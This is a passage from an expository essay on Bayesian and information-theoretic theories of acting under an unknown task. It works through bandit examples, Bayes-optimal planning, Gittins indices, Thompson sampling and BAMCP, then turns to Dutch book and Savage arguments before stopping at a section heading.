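# Acting well when the task is unknown: Bayesian and information-theoretic theories, and whether trained agents match them

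## What it means to act without knowing the task

In a two-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses which of two levers to pull, and each lever pays out at a fixed rate that the agent does not know. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. This is one of the simplest examples of a much wider problem, which is that an agent often has to act before it knows what its surroundings reward. Each action therefore affects both what the agent earns and what it learns. Bayesian decision theory defines what acting well means in this situation, and information theory adds ways to measure how uncertain the agent is and how much an observation would help. The two-lever case is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary of both theories.

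Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, credits the first statement of the two-armed bandit problem to Thompson, a Yale biostatistician who in 1933 wanted to use an experiment's early results to guide its later stages. Robbins posed the problem again in 1952, apparently unaware of Thompson's work, and it got its name in 1956. Peter Whittle recalled that it so exhausted Allied analysts during the Second World War that someone suggested dropping it over Germany as intellectual sabotage. In the medical version, the two levers are treatments and each pull gives one of them to a patient, so the patients who supply the evidence also need the treatment to work.

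Suppose that each pull gives a *reward* of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The *task*, written θ, is the unknown feature of the environment that determines how observations and rewards depend on actions. Here, θ is the pair of success probabilities for the left and right levers. The agent has a fixed number of pulls, T, called the *horizon*. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) defines the agent's history as the sequence of actions taken and rewards received. A *policy* is a rule that maps every possible history to the next action, such as "always pull left" or "stay with a lever until it fails, then switch". The horizon matters because what the agent learns from a pull is only useful for later pulls. On the last pull, it may as well take whichever lever looks better, but with a thousand pulls left, trying the one that looks worse can increase its total reward.

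### Learning from what the levers pay

A Bayesian agent starts by giving each possible task a probability. These probabilities are the *prior*. After seeing data x, the agent replaces them with the *posterior*, which it computes by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | x) = P(x | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(x | θ′) P(θ′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the tasks under consideration. Each task's probability goes up or down according to how well it predicted the data relative to the average across all the tasks. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) derives the rule using only the definition of conditional probability, provided that the candidate tasks exclude one another and their prior probabilities sum to one.

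The 1956 paper that coined the term "two-armed bandit" began with an easy case, in which the agent knows the two payout rates but not which lever has which. Suppose the rates are 75% and 25%, and the two possible arrangements, or tasks, are equally likely. The agent pulls left and wins. A win had probability 0.75 if left is the good lever and 0.25 if it is the bad one, so the posterior probability that left is good is now 0.75. To forecast the next pull of the left lever, the agent averages the win probabilities under the two tasks, weighted by the posterior: 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625. This average is the *posterior predictive*. For the right lever, it has dropped to 0.375, even though the agent has never pulled that lever.

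Usually the agent does not know the rates either. The conventional assumption is then a uniform prior on each lever, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible and the two levers independent. A single lever is now the same thing as a coin of unknown bias, where θ stands for the probability of heads. A particular sequence with h heads in n tosses has probability θ^h (1 − θ)^(n − h). The uniform prior leaves that shape alone, so the posterior is a curve proportional to the same expression, which statisticians call the Beta(h + 1, n − h + 1) distribution. The forecast for the next toss is the average of θ over this curve:

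P(heads next) = ∫ θ^(h+1) (1 − θ)^(n−h) dθ / ∫ θ^h (1 − θ)^(n−h) dθ

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The numerator equals (h + 1)! (n − h)! / (n + 2)! and the denominator equals h! (n − h)! / (n + 1)!, so their ratio is (h + 1)/(n + 2). Laplace found this formula, called the rule of succession, in the eighteenth century. It gives 1/2 before any toss and 2/3 after one toss that lands heads.

The predictor needs only the number of heads and tails so far, not their order. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) draws the predictor as a diagram in which every node is a pair of counts, heads and tails, and every toss moves the predictor along one arrow. A head followed by a tail leads to the same node as a tail followed by a head. Ten tosses can produce 1,024 different sequences but only 11 pairs of counts. The counts are a *sufficient statistic*, a summary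 of the history that keeps everything relevant to prediction or action. They are sufficient here because the tosses are *exchangeable*, meaning that the probability of a sequence does not depend on its order.

The forecast itself is not such a summary, because two agents with the same forecast can have different amounts left to learn. An agent that has seen seven heads in ten tosses gives heads a probability of 8/12, or 2/3, and so does an agent that has seen a single toss land heads. If the next toss is a tail, the first agent's forecast falls only to 8/13, about 0.62, while the second's falls to 1/2. An agent deciding whether to experiment needs to know how much it has left to learn, so for the two-lever problem Jacko keeps four counts, the successes and failures on each lever.

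The formula also shows how the prior affects the forecast. A uniform prior acts like one imaginary head and one imaginary tail seen before the first toss. An agent with long experience of ordinary coins might reasonably start with fifty imaginary heads and fifty imaginary tails, and after seven heads in ten tosses its forecast would be 57/110, or about 0.52. The data alone do not determine whether this forecast or the one from the uniform prior is right.

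No amount of data lets an agent learn a task that its prior left out. Suppose an agent considers only two possible probabilities of heads, 0.25 and 0.75, and starts with even odds between them, but the coin is fair. Each head multiplies its odds on 0.75 by three and each tail divides them by three, so whenever heads lead by four, the agent holds odds of 81 to 1 on 0.75, although the true value is 0.5. Leads of that size are common in a long run of fair tosses. Ortega and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming a *realisable* setting, in which the true task is among those the agent considers.

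Given a prior, we can calculate how much reward an agent should expect to lose by not knowing the task. *Regret* is the reward an agent loses compared with a stated reference, most often an agent that knows the task and always pulls the better lever. Under uniform priors, the better of the two levers has an average success rate of 2/3, because both rates lie below x with probability x², and a quantity with that distribution has mean 2/3. Over 100 pulls, an agent that knows the task can expect about 66.7 successes. One that ignores its results and picks at random can expect 50, a regret of 16.7. No policy can bring expected regret to zero without knowing the task, since the first pull is a guess. Positive regret therefore does not show that an agent has behaved badly. To judge that, we need to compare its regret with that of the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest expected total reward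 over tasks drawn from the prior.

### Measuring uncertainty and the price of a poor forecast

Counts describe what an agent has seen, but they do not by themselves measure how uncertain it is. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, looked for a measure that would depend on nothing but the probabilities of the possible outcomes. It had to vary smoothly with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely outcomes, and give a consistent total when someone breaks one choice into successive smaller ones. Shannon proved that only one formula, up to the choice of unit, meets these requirements:

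H = −Σ p log p

This is the *entropy*. It is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain and greatest when all outcomes are equally likely. A toss of a coin known to be fair has an entropy of 1 bit, and a toss of a coin known to land heads 75% of the time has 0.81 bits.

*Log loss* scores a single forecast as minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A confident forecast that turns out wrong therefore has a large loss, and giving zero probability to something that then occurs has an infinite loss. Suppose the coin lands heads, heads, tails. The rule of succession gave these outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, which multiply to 1/12, for a total log loss of about 3.58 bits. A forecaster who knew that the bias was 0.75 would have had a loss of 2.83 bits. The difference, 0.75 bits, is the regret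 of the forecaster who didn't know the bias, measured here in prediction loss instead of reward.

Averaging such differences over the true probabilities leads to the *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler, after the two statisticians whose 1951 paper the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kullback–Leibler information* cites. If outcomes follow a distribution P and the forecaster uses Q, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q),

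the average extra log loss from forecasting with Q when P is true. Someone who always forecasts 50% for a coin with bias 0.75 pays 1 bit per toss where 0.81 would do, so the divergence is 0.19 bits. It is zero only if the two distributions agree. It is also not a distance in the ordinary sense, since swapping P and Q changes the answer: forecasting 75% for a fair coin costs an extra 0.21 bits.

*Information gain* is the expected fall in entropy about some quantity from making an observation. The earlier coin has a bias of either 0.25 or 0.75, with even odds, so the uncertainty about its bias is 1 bit. Whichever way the first toss lands, the posterior will favour one bias by 0.75 to 0.25, with an entropy of 0.81 bits, so the gain is 0.19 bits. The change in entropy from the second toss depends on how it lands. If the first toss was a head, a second head would raise the probability of the higher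 bias to 0.9 and cut the entropy to 0.47 bits, while a tail would return the agent to even odds and 1 bit of uncertainty. A head has a probability of 0.625, so the expected entropy after the second toss is 0.67 bits and the gain is 0.14 bits. Shannon showed that an observation cannot increase entropy on average, although a particular outcome can, as the tail does here.

The 0.19 bits from the first toss match the KL divergence computed earlier because both measure the same information gain. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) describes information gain in two equivalent ways, as the drop in entropy from prior to posterior and as the expected KL divergence between the posterior and the prior. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) adds a description in the opposite direction, as the amount by which knowing θ would reduce uncertainty about the observation. For this coin, all three equal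 0.19 bits.

The definition does not include reward. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed the measure for experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". An agent at the levers is trying to collect reward. If it is already certain that the right lever gives a reward less than 30% of the time and the left one more than 60%, each further pull on the right would waste a turn, even though it would still bring information about the exact rate.

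### When part of the state is hidden

A *Markov decision process* is the standard mathematical description of acting over time when nothing relevant is hidden. At each step the agent sees the current state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the reward and the new state depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent got there.

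In a *partially observable* Markov decision process, the agent has to infer the state from observations that depend on it. An unknown task can be treated as a part of the state that never changes and that the agent never sees directly.

A standard way to recover the fully visible case is to treat the agent's posterior as the state, called a *belief state*. The current belief, the action and the next observation together determine the next belief, so nothing relevant remains hidden. In the bandit, the four counts specify the belief state. If the left lever has s successes and f failures so far, then under a uniform prior another pull succeeds with probability (s + 1)/(s + f + 2), which raises the success count to s + 1. Otherwise the failure count rises to f + 1.

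### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Jacko quotes Robbins as writing that the bandit represents in simplified form the question of "how we learn—or should learn—from past experience". How an agent should act is a matter for argument and mathematics. The prior, the reward and the horizon determine the best policy, whether or not any real agent has ever used it. One can dispute these assumptions, or the aim of maximising expected reward, but observing agents will not settle that dispute.

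Researchers can test whether a trained agent matches the standard by showing it a history and comparing its forecast or next action with the Bayesian one. They usually test neural networks trained on many tasks, with a memory that lets them adapt to a new task without changing their weights. The comparison always assumes a particular prior, so a network that fails to match may still match a Bayesian with a different prior. For example, a network that has seen h heads in n tosses and forecasts heads with probability (h + ½)/(n + 1) departs from the rule of succession, but it agrees exactly with a Bayesian who began with half an imaginary head and half an imaginary tail.

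Behaving like a Bayesian agent does not show that an agent holds something like a posterior. Ortega and colleagues are careful to say that trained systems behave "as if" they had a probabilistic model. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes agents that "behave alike" from agents that also share "a similar computational structure". In the coin example, a program that stores two counts and computes (h + 1)/(n + 2) contains no curve over possible biases, although its counts determine that curve completely. A lookup table with an entry for every sequence of up to ten flips would produce the same forecasts up to that length, but it would store head-tail and tail-head as separate entries. It seems fair to say that the counting program holds something like a posterior and that the table does so much less clearly, but only an examination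 of what each one stores could tell them apart.

Conversely, an agent can estimate the hidden quantity well but use that estimate poorly. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tests language models for this by asking separately for the hidden quantity, such as the type of film viewer who gave a set of ratings, and for a forecast that depends on it, such as that viewer's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type better, but their forecasts did not reliably improve to match.

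## The Bayes-optimal policy: what it does and why it is hard to compute

An agent with an accurate posterior still has to choose a lever. The smallest interesting case has two pulls. The agent knows that the left lever succeeds 55% of the time. It has never tried the right lever and puts a uniform prior on its success rate, so it forecasts a 50% chance of success. If the agent always takes the lever with the higher forecast, it will pull left twice and expect 1.10 successes.

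Suppose it pulls right first instead. It expects 0.5 successes from that pull. If the pull succeeds, the rule of succession raises the forecast for the right lever to 2/3, and the agent pulls right again. If it fails, the forecast drops to 1/3, and the agent goes back to the left lever, which still pays 0.55. Both outcomes have a probability of 1/2, so the plan is worth

0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108.

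This is slightly more than 1.10, so the Bayes-optimal policy starts with the lever that looks worse. Pulling left first and right second is worth only 1.05, because the agent then learns about the right lever only after its last pull.

If the left lever pays k instead of 0.55, pulling right first is worth 0.5 + 1/3 + k/2 and pulling left both times is worth 2k. The two are equal at k = 5/9 (about 0.556), and exploring is better whenever k is lower. The break-even point rises to 13/22 (about 0.591) with three pulls and to 0.616 with four, since the agent has more chances to use what it learns. Each calculation works backwards from the last pull. It finds the best choice there for every set of results the agent might have seen by then, and uses the values of those choices to find the best choice one pull earlier.

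### Turning an unknown task into a known problem

Richard Bellman named this backward calculation *dynamic programming*. It ordinarily requires the agent to know the probability of every consequence of every action, which an agent facing an unknown task does not know. Van Hee's (1978) history of the field credits Bellman with noticing in 1961 that a Bayesian agent can meet this requirement by treating its belief as part of the state, because it can then calculate the probability of every change in the combined state.

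In a richer environment, such as a maze, the agent also has a visible state, its location. A *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process* combines the visible state s and the belief b into a single state, which researchers call a *hyperstate*. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the equation for its value, which takes the following form if b′ stands for the updated belief:

V\*(s, b) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, b, a) V\*(s′, b′) ]

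- V\*(s, b) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from here on.
- R(s, a) is the immediate reward for action a. If the agent does not know the rewards either, this becomes their average under b.
- γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the two-pull problem, γ is 1 and the process simply stops after the second pull.
- P(s′ | s, b, a) is the posterior predictive for the next state, and the sum runs over all possible next states s′.
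- b′ is the belief that Bayes' rule produces once the agent has seen where the action led.

This equation has no separate term that rewards exploration. An action that teaches the agent something useful leads to beliefs under which it expects more reward, which already raises V\*(s′, b′). *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that, for the same reason, an optimal agent reduces only the uncertainty that affects its future reward. It will not investigate a part of the maze it has no reason to enter.

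Engineers studied the same problem in control theory. In 1960, Alexander Feldbaum published a theory of *dual control*, for systems whose characteristics the controller does not know at the start. The controller must both steer the system and experiment on it, and these aims can conflict. For example, testing the brakes of an unfamiliar car makes the journey less smooth but later braking safer. Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming solves the problem in principle, though often not in practice. According to van Hee, Hinderer gave the first systematic proof in 1970 that the unknown problem and its belief-state version are equivalent, for countable sets of states and actions. Duff's doctoral thesis, *Optimal learning* (2002), combined the Bayes-adaptive formulation with the simulation methods of reinforcement learning, and later work on planning usually cites it.

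### What information is worth

In the two-pull problem, pulling right first lowers the expected reward of the first pull by 0.05, from 0.55 to 0.5. It also raises the expected reward of the second pull from 0.55 to 0.608, because the agent can choose the second lever after seeing the first result. This gain of 0.058 is the *value of information*, the increase in expected reward from deciding after the evidence arrives instead of before. It exceeds the loss on the first pull by 0.008, the same margin as before.

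Unlike information gain, this value depends on the rewards. A first pull on the right lever provides about 0.28 bits of information on its rate, whatever the left lever pays. But if the left lever paid 0.70, that information would be worth nothing to an agent with one pull remaining, because even a success would raise the forecast for the right lever only to 2/3. The agent would pull the left lever either way.

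Now suppose that the agent has a single pull, but can first watch someone else try the right lever. Watching costs nothing and raises its expected reward from 0.55 to 0.608. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence of this kind never lowers expected utility. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof, which depends on one inequality. If e stands for the possible results of an observation and U(a) for the utility of action a, then

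Σ P(e) max E[U(a) | e] ≥ max Σ P(e) E[U(a) | e],

where the sums run over the results and each maximum is over the actions. On the right, the agent has to choose one action for all results. On the left, it can choose the best action for each result. It could still choose the same action every time, so having the choice cannot make it worse off in expectation. The two sides are equal when a single action is best whatever the result, as with the left lever at 0.70.

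Others reached this conclusion before Good. Torsell notes that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, that the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and that Leonard Savage included a proof in a 1954 book.

Ahmed and Salow spell out the theorem's conditions in *Don't Look Now*. The observation must not use up anything of value, including time and other opportunities. Making it must not affect the events that the success of the agent's actions depends on. The agent must maximise expected utility and update by Bayes' rule. A pull on the right lever uses up one of two turns, so it fails the first condition, and the agent has to weigh the pull's benefit against the loss of that turn.

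Ahmed and Salow also argue that the proof relies on a less obvious assumption, that an agent can tell exactly what evidence it has received. Their counterexample is a clock with 60 positions, no markings and a single hand. A glance reveals the position only to within one place on either side. The agent can bet that the position is odd or that it is even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of these are even, so the agent bets on even and loses. The same thing happens at every position, so the agent knows before looking that it will lose 60 cents if it looks. The example works only if an agent that has narrowed the position down to 52, 53 and 54 cannot tell that this is what it has learned. Otherwise it could work out that the hand is at 53, the middle position. Ahmed and Salow accept that philosophers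 disagree about whether this is possible. The problem does not arise with the levers, where the agent sees a plain success or failure.

### The Gittins index

With two pulls left, the break-even rate of 5/9 measures how attractive the untried lever is, including what the agent could learn from it. The *Gittins index* applies the same idea to an agent that discounts future rewards. It is the payout at which using a known lever from the start would be just as good as trying the unknown one with the option of switching to the known lever later. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) describes the principle as comparing every uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

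Gittins proved that, under certain conditions, an agent choosing among levers with unknown payoffs acts optimally if it always pulls the lever with the highest index, a number calculated from that lever alone. A problem with ten levers therefore splits into ten much smaller problems. The result was a surprise. Scully and Terenin repeat Peter Whittle's story about an eminent colleague who, when asked how he would react to a solution, replied that the bandit problem was "not of such a nature that it can be solved".

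The index is higher than the forecast because it includes the value of learning. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) gives an example with a discount factor of 0.95. Under a uniform prior, a lever with 16 successes and 18 failures has a forecast of 17/36, or about 0.472, but its index is 0.5044. The agent should therefore choose it over a lever known to pay 0.5, although this raises the total discounted value only from 10.084 to 10.088.

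An agent can choose badly if it looks only one step ahead, picking the observation that would most improve its position if it then had to stop. Scully and Terenin show this with a problem that economists call Pandora's box. The agent can keep the contents of only one box. It has already opened a box containing 10, and it can open either of two others for a fee of 1 each. Box A contains 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing, while box B contains 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. If the agent could open only one more box, A would be better, with an expected result of 11 against 10.6. But the agent can open the other box if the first is empty, so starting with B is worth 11.4 and starting with A is worth 11.3. The indices give the right order without comparing whole plans. A box's index is the guaranteed prize g at which the expected gain from opening the box equals the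 fee. For A, (14 − g)/2 = 1 when g is 12. For B, (18 − g)/5 = 1 when g is 13, so the agent should open B first.

The theorem requires the levers to be independent. If an agent knows the two payout rates but not which lever has which, pulling one lever also gives it information about the other, and indices computed separately for each lever leave out some of that information. The theorem also requires unpulled levers to stay unchanged. A fixed number of pulls violates this, because each pull brings the deadline closer for all the levers. (The two-pull problem avoids this difficulty because only one of its levers is unknown.) In a maze, an action also changes which actions are available next. Duff and Barto, in *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, describe the general problem as intractable.

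### Thompson sampling

*Thompson sampling*, which Thompson proposed in 1933 for clinical trials, needs much less computation because it does not plan over beliefs. The agent draws one task at random from the posterior, takes the action that would be best if that task were the true one, updates the posterior on the result and draws again. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains that the agent therefore chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the evidence so far.

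In the two-pull problem, the agent draws a rate for the right lever and pulls right if the draw is above 0.55. Under the uniform prior this happens 45% of the time. The first pull is therefore worth 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.5275. The second depends on what happened on the first:

| First pull | Probability | Chance of pulling right next | Expected reward from second pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.5275 |
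| Right, success | 0.225 | 0.6975 | 0.6314 |
| Right, failure | 0.225 | 0.2025 | 0.5061 |

Weighting the last column by the probabilities gives 0.546, for a total of about 1.074. The Bayes-optimal policy earns 1.108, and even an agent that never explores earns 1.10. Thompson sampling falls short mainly because it keeps exploring on the last pull, when the agent can no longer use what it learns. After a failure on the right lever, for example, it pulls right again 20% of the time, although its forecast for that lever is 1/3 and the left lever pays 0.55. An agent that used Thompson sampling for the first pull and then took the lever with the higher forecast would earn 1.104. The rule doesn't depend on how many pulls remain, so it would have the same 45% chance of starting with the right lever if there were a thousand pulls.

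Two pulls are an unusually harsh test of the method, however. Over a long horizon, continued exploration protects the agent from settling too early on a poor lever, and researchers have proved upper bounds on the method's regret. Russo and colleagues ran ten thousand simulations of a thousand pulls each, using three levers with success rates of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. An agent that always took the lever with the highest forecast sometimes got stuck on a worse one. Two early successes on the 0.7 lever were enough to cause this, because the forecasts for the other two levers stayed at 0.5 and the agent never tried them.

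Thompson sampling also rarely pulls levers that are almost certainly bad. In another of their examples, the agent is nearly sure that one lever yields about 0.6 and another about 0.4. It has tried a third lever only a few times and expects it to yield 0.4 too. Thompson sampling chooses the first lever about 82% of the time, the barely tested one 18% of the time and the well-tested poor one almost never. Random exploration would choose the last two equally often.

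When rewards depend on a sequence of actions, the agent also has to decide how long to act on each task it draws. Suppose it starts in a corridor, ten steps from either end, and knows only that one end holds a reward. If it draws a new task at every step, it is equally likely to step left or right each time, and its chance of reaching an end in ten steps is 1 in 512. If it keeps its first draw, it walks straight to one end and learns where the reward is. Russo and colleagues therefore recommend drawing once per episode.

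### Why exact solutions become impractical

With two unknown levers and 100 pulls, the agent's four counts can take about 4.6 million combinations, which a computer can work through. With ten unknown levers, there are twenty counts and about 3 × 10²² combinations. The number of possibilities also grows quickly in problems with visible states. With five states and two actions, each step can branch in ten ways, so looking ten steps ahead means considering up to ten billion sequences. Duff's thesis describes the number of hyperstates as growing exponentially with the planning horizon.

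Early attempts to compute the policy were slow even on very small problems. Van Hee reports that James Martin's examples from 1967, with only two states and two actions, already took a great deal of computing time, and that in 1973 Satia and Lave considered a problem with four states and two actions to be of moderate size. Computers are much faster now, but each extra step of lookahead multiplies the work, so the added speed allows only a few more steps.

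Most approximations therefore examine only some of the possible futures. A prominent example is *Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning*, or BAMCP, which Guez and colleagues introduced. Before each real action, the program simulates many possible futures, using a single task drawn from the posterior to generate all the outcomes in each one. The simulated agent doesn't know which task was drawn and has to choose its actions from the simulated history alone, just as the real agent would. The estimated value of an action therefore includes the benefit of the information it provides. Thompson sampling also draws a task from the posterior, but then acts as if that task were certain, so it never compares how much different actions would reveal about the true task.

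The program stores the simulated histories as a tree. At each branching point, it keeps the average total reward that followed each action, and it chooses the action with the highest value of

average reward + c √(log N / n),

where N counts the visits to that branching point, n counts the times the program has tried the action there, and c is a constant. The second term is larger for rarely tried actions, which keeps the program from giving up on them too soon. When a simulation goes beyond the edge of the tree, the program adds a new branching point and finishes the simulation with a simple default policy. When its time runs out, the real agent takes the action with the highest average at the root.

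BAMCP saves a great deal of computation by never applying Bayes' rule inside the tree. It does not need to, because sorting the sampled rates by their simulated outcomes has the same effect. Suppose the program draws a thousand rates for the right lever from the uniform prior and simulates one pull with each. About 500 of the pulls succeed, and high rates are more common among those 500 than in the original thousand. The average rate among them is about 2/3, which is the forecast Bayes' rule gives after a success. Guez and colleagues proved that the same thing happens at every branching point, so the estimated values approach the Bayes-optimal ones, to within a chosen precision, as the number of simulations grows.

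They then tested BAMCP on four standard problems, and it came first on all of them. The rivals came close only when they were tuned to the particular problem. In a maze with 264 states and three flags to collect, BAMCP earned an average of 965 over 20,000 steps, compared with 671 for the best rival they ran themselves and 818 for an older method whose published result they quoted. On a much simpler problem with nine states, it earned 387.6 against a rival's 386.

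Nobody could compute the optimum for the maze, so these scores do not show how far BAMCP was from optimal. For bandits, Gittins indices give the exact answer, and BAMCP's choices approached it, though slowly when two actions were nearly tied, as with the lever whose index is 0.5044. Guez and colleagues also warn that this kind of search can go wrong for a long time if the best plan lies in a part of the tree that looks poor at first.

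Exact planning is still infeasible for many problems. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) still describes BAMCP as a popular way to avoid this difficulty, and adapts it to tasks written in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "reach the exit without entering the red room". A simulation can stop early with a value of zero once the simulated agent breaks such a requirement. Another approach is to train a neural network on many sampled tasks, so that most of the computation happens before the agent has to act.

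### An average over tasks

Because the Bayes-optimal policy maximises an average over the prior, it need not do best on any particular task, or even on most of them. In the two-pull problem, if the right lever's true rate is θ, then pulling right first earns

θ + θ² + 0.55(1 − θ),

which exceeds 1.10 only when θ is above 0.55. The uniform prior gives this a probability of 45%. The optimal policy therefore does worse than staying left on 55% of tasks, and comes out ahead overall because its gains are larger than its losses. At θ = 0.9 it gains about 0.67 successes, and at θ = 0.2 it loses 0.42.

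Van Hee observes that one policy does best on every task only in trivial cases, so any standard has to combine results across tasks. The Bayesian standard weights each task by its prior probability. *Minimax* instead judges a policy by its result on the worst task. A minimax agent would never try the right lever, even with a million pulls ahead, because that lever might never pay. Van Hee rejects minimax because of its odd implications.

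A Bayes-optimal agent may also never discover which lever is better. Once it has abandoned the right lever for the left one, whose rate it already knows, further pulls teach it nothing, so it has no reason to go back. In the two-pull problem, the agent abandons the right lever if the first pull fails, which happens one time in ten even when that lever's rate is 0.9. With more pulls available, it takes more bad luck to make the agent switch, but an agent that discounts the future can still abandon the better lever permanently.

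The policy can also do badly if the prior poorly describes the tasks the agent meets. Suppose low rates are more common than the uniform prior assumes, so that the right lever's rate follows a Beta(1, 2) distribution, with an average of 1/3. Pulling right first then earns 0.87 successes on average, compared with 1.10 from staying left. Guez and colleagues found a similar effect on an infinite grid where each row and column had its own tendency to contain rewards. BAMCP collected less reward when they swapped the row and column settings in its prior than when it had the correct prior.

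## Should an agent act this way? The arguments and the objections

The Bayes-optimal policy maximizes average reward over a prior. An agent could reject that standard because it refuses to assign probabilities to tasks it knows nothing about, or because it cares more about the worst task than the average one. Between the 1920s and the 1950s, several authors tried to show that such an agent falls short of standards it already accepts. Their arguments start from different premises and reach different conclusions, and none supports everything a Bayesian agent does.

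### Dutch books

Suppose an agent is 60% confident that the left lever is the better one and 50% confident that it is not. It should consider 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if left is better, and 50 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it is not. An opponent who sells it both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whether or not left is better. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*. Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea in passing in a 1926 essay, and Bruno de Finetti developed it in 1937.

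The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* presents an argument that degrees of belief should obey the axioms of probability. The axioms require that no probability is negative, that certain truths have probability 1, and that the probabilities of incompatible propositions add up. One premise is that an agent with degree of belief q in a proposition should be willing to buy or sell, for q dollars, a ticket that pays a dollar if the proposition is true. If the agent's prices break the axioms, some set of bets at those prices guarantees it a loss. Another premise is that being open to a sure loss is a defect. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved a converse, that if the prices obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

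This argument covers only beliefs held at a single moment, but David Lewis extended it to learning. In the earlier example of levers that pay 75% and 25% of the time, a win on the left should raise the probability that left is the good one from 0.5 to 0.75. Suppose the agent plans to raise it only to 0.6. Before the pull, an opponent sells the agent a 75-cent ticket that pays a dollar if left is good, with a full refund if the pull fails. The agent's current beliefs make this a fair price. If the pull succeeds, the opponent buys the ticket back for 60 cents, which the agent now considers fair, and the agent has lost 15 cents. To make the loss certain, the opponent also sells the agent beforehand, for 7.5 cents, a ticket that pays 15 cents if the pull succeeds. The agent then loses 7.5 cents whether or not the pull succeeds.

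The opponent can arrange this only because the agent has settled on its rule in advance. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that the same strategy doesn't work against an agent with no fixed plan for changing its beliefs. The argument also requires that the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another. J. Dmitri Gallow showed in 2019 that when they overlap, an opponent can sometimes guarantee a loss to an agent that follows Bayes' rule. The 60-position clock is such a case, because glances at neighbouring positions leave overlapping sets of possibilities.

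An agent can also avoid a Dutch book by refusing to bet. Alan Hájek observed that an opponent who took the other side of every bet would give the same agent a sure gain. Defenders reply that the loss is only a symptom of inconsistent valuations. The two tickets together are certain to pay $1, so an agent that values them at $1.10 is valuing a certain dollar at $1.10, even if nobody trades with it. Ramsey, in his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, likewise treated the laws of probability as a consistency condition on acting to maximise expected utility.

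This reply relies more heavily on the premise that connects beliefs with prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this premise already assumes that the probabilities of a proposition and its negation sum to one, which is part of what the argument is meant to prove. The axioms also require full confidence in every logical truth. Someone who is 50% confident in a difficult theorem violates them, but may be responding sensibly to the evidence.

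### Savage's representation theorem

*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; revised edition of a 1954 book) starts with preferences instead of prices. In its theory, a *state* specifies everything relevant that the agent does not know, *consequences* are what the agent cares about, and an *act* assigns a consequence to every state. In the lever problem, a state would specify the two success rates and the result of every possible pull, and an act would be a whole policy.

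Savage calls choosing a complete plan at the outset the "Look before you leap" principle. He admits that applying it to a whole life would be "utterly ridiculous", and that people cannot plan even a picnic that way. The theory therefore applies to "small worlds", simplified decision problems that a person has to use judgement to define.

Seven postulates restrict the agent's preferences among acts. One requires a *simple ordering*, meaning that the agent can compare any two acts and that, if it prefers neither f to g nor g to h, it does not prefer f to h. Another comes from the *sure-thing principle*. Savage's example is a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and also if he knew the Democrats would. He should then buy it without knowing who will win. In the formal version, the choice between two acts does not depend on the states in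 which they have the same consequence. Another postulate, a technical one, requires that the agent can divide the states into very small events.

By the theorem, an agent whose preferences satisfy all seven postulates acts as if it had a probability for every event and a utility for every consequence, and preferred acts with higher expected utility. According to *Savage's subjective expected utility model*, the preferences fix the probabilities uniquely, and fix the utilities except for the choice of zero and unit. The agent need not calculate the probabilities or the utilities. Two agents with opposite opinions about the levers can both satisfy the postulates, so the postulates do not require any particular prior.

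Savage used the postulates mainly "to police my own decisions for consistency". He did not think he could refute someone who knowingly broke them. He could only report that if he found himself preferring f to g, g to h and h to f, he would feel as uncomfortable as if he had found a contradiction in his beliefs.

The proof also depends on assumptions that are not among the postulates. One of these, as Gaifman and Liu (2017) point out in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, is that every consequence has a constant act, which produces that consequence in every state. A traveller choosing between a plane and a train would have to consider an act whose consequence is arriving by plane, even in states where the airline has cancelled the flight. Gaifman and Liu prove that two constant acts, one better than the other, are enough if each act has finitely many possible consequences.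 This repairs one weakness of the theorem, but the theorem still assumes an agent with unlimited powers of deduction.

### Wald's complete class theorem

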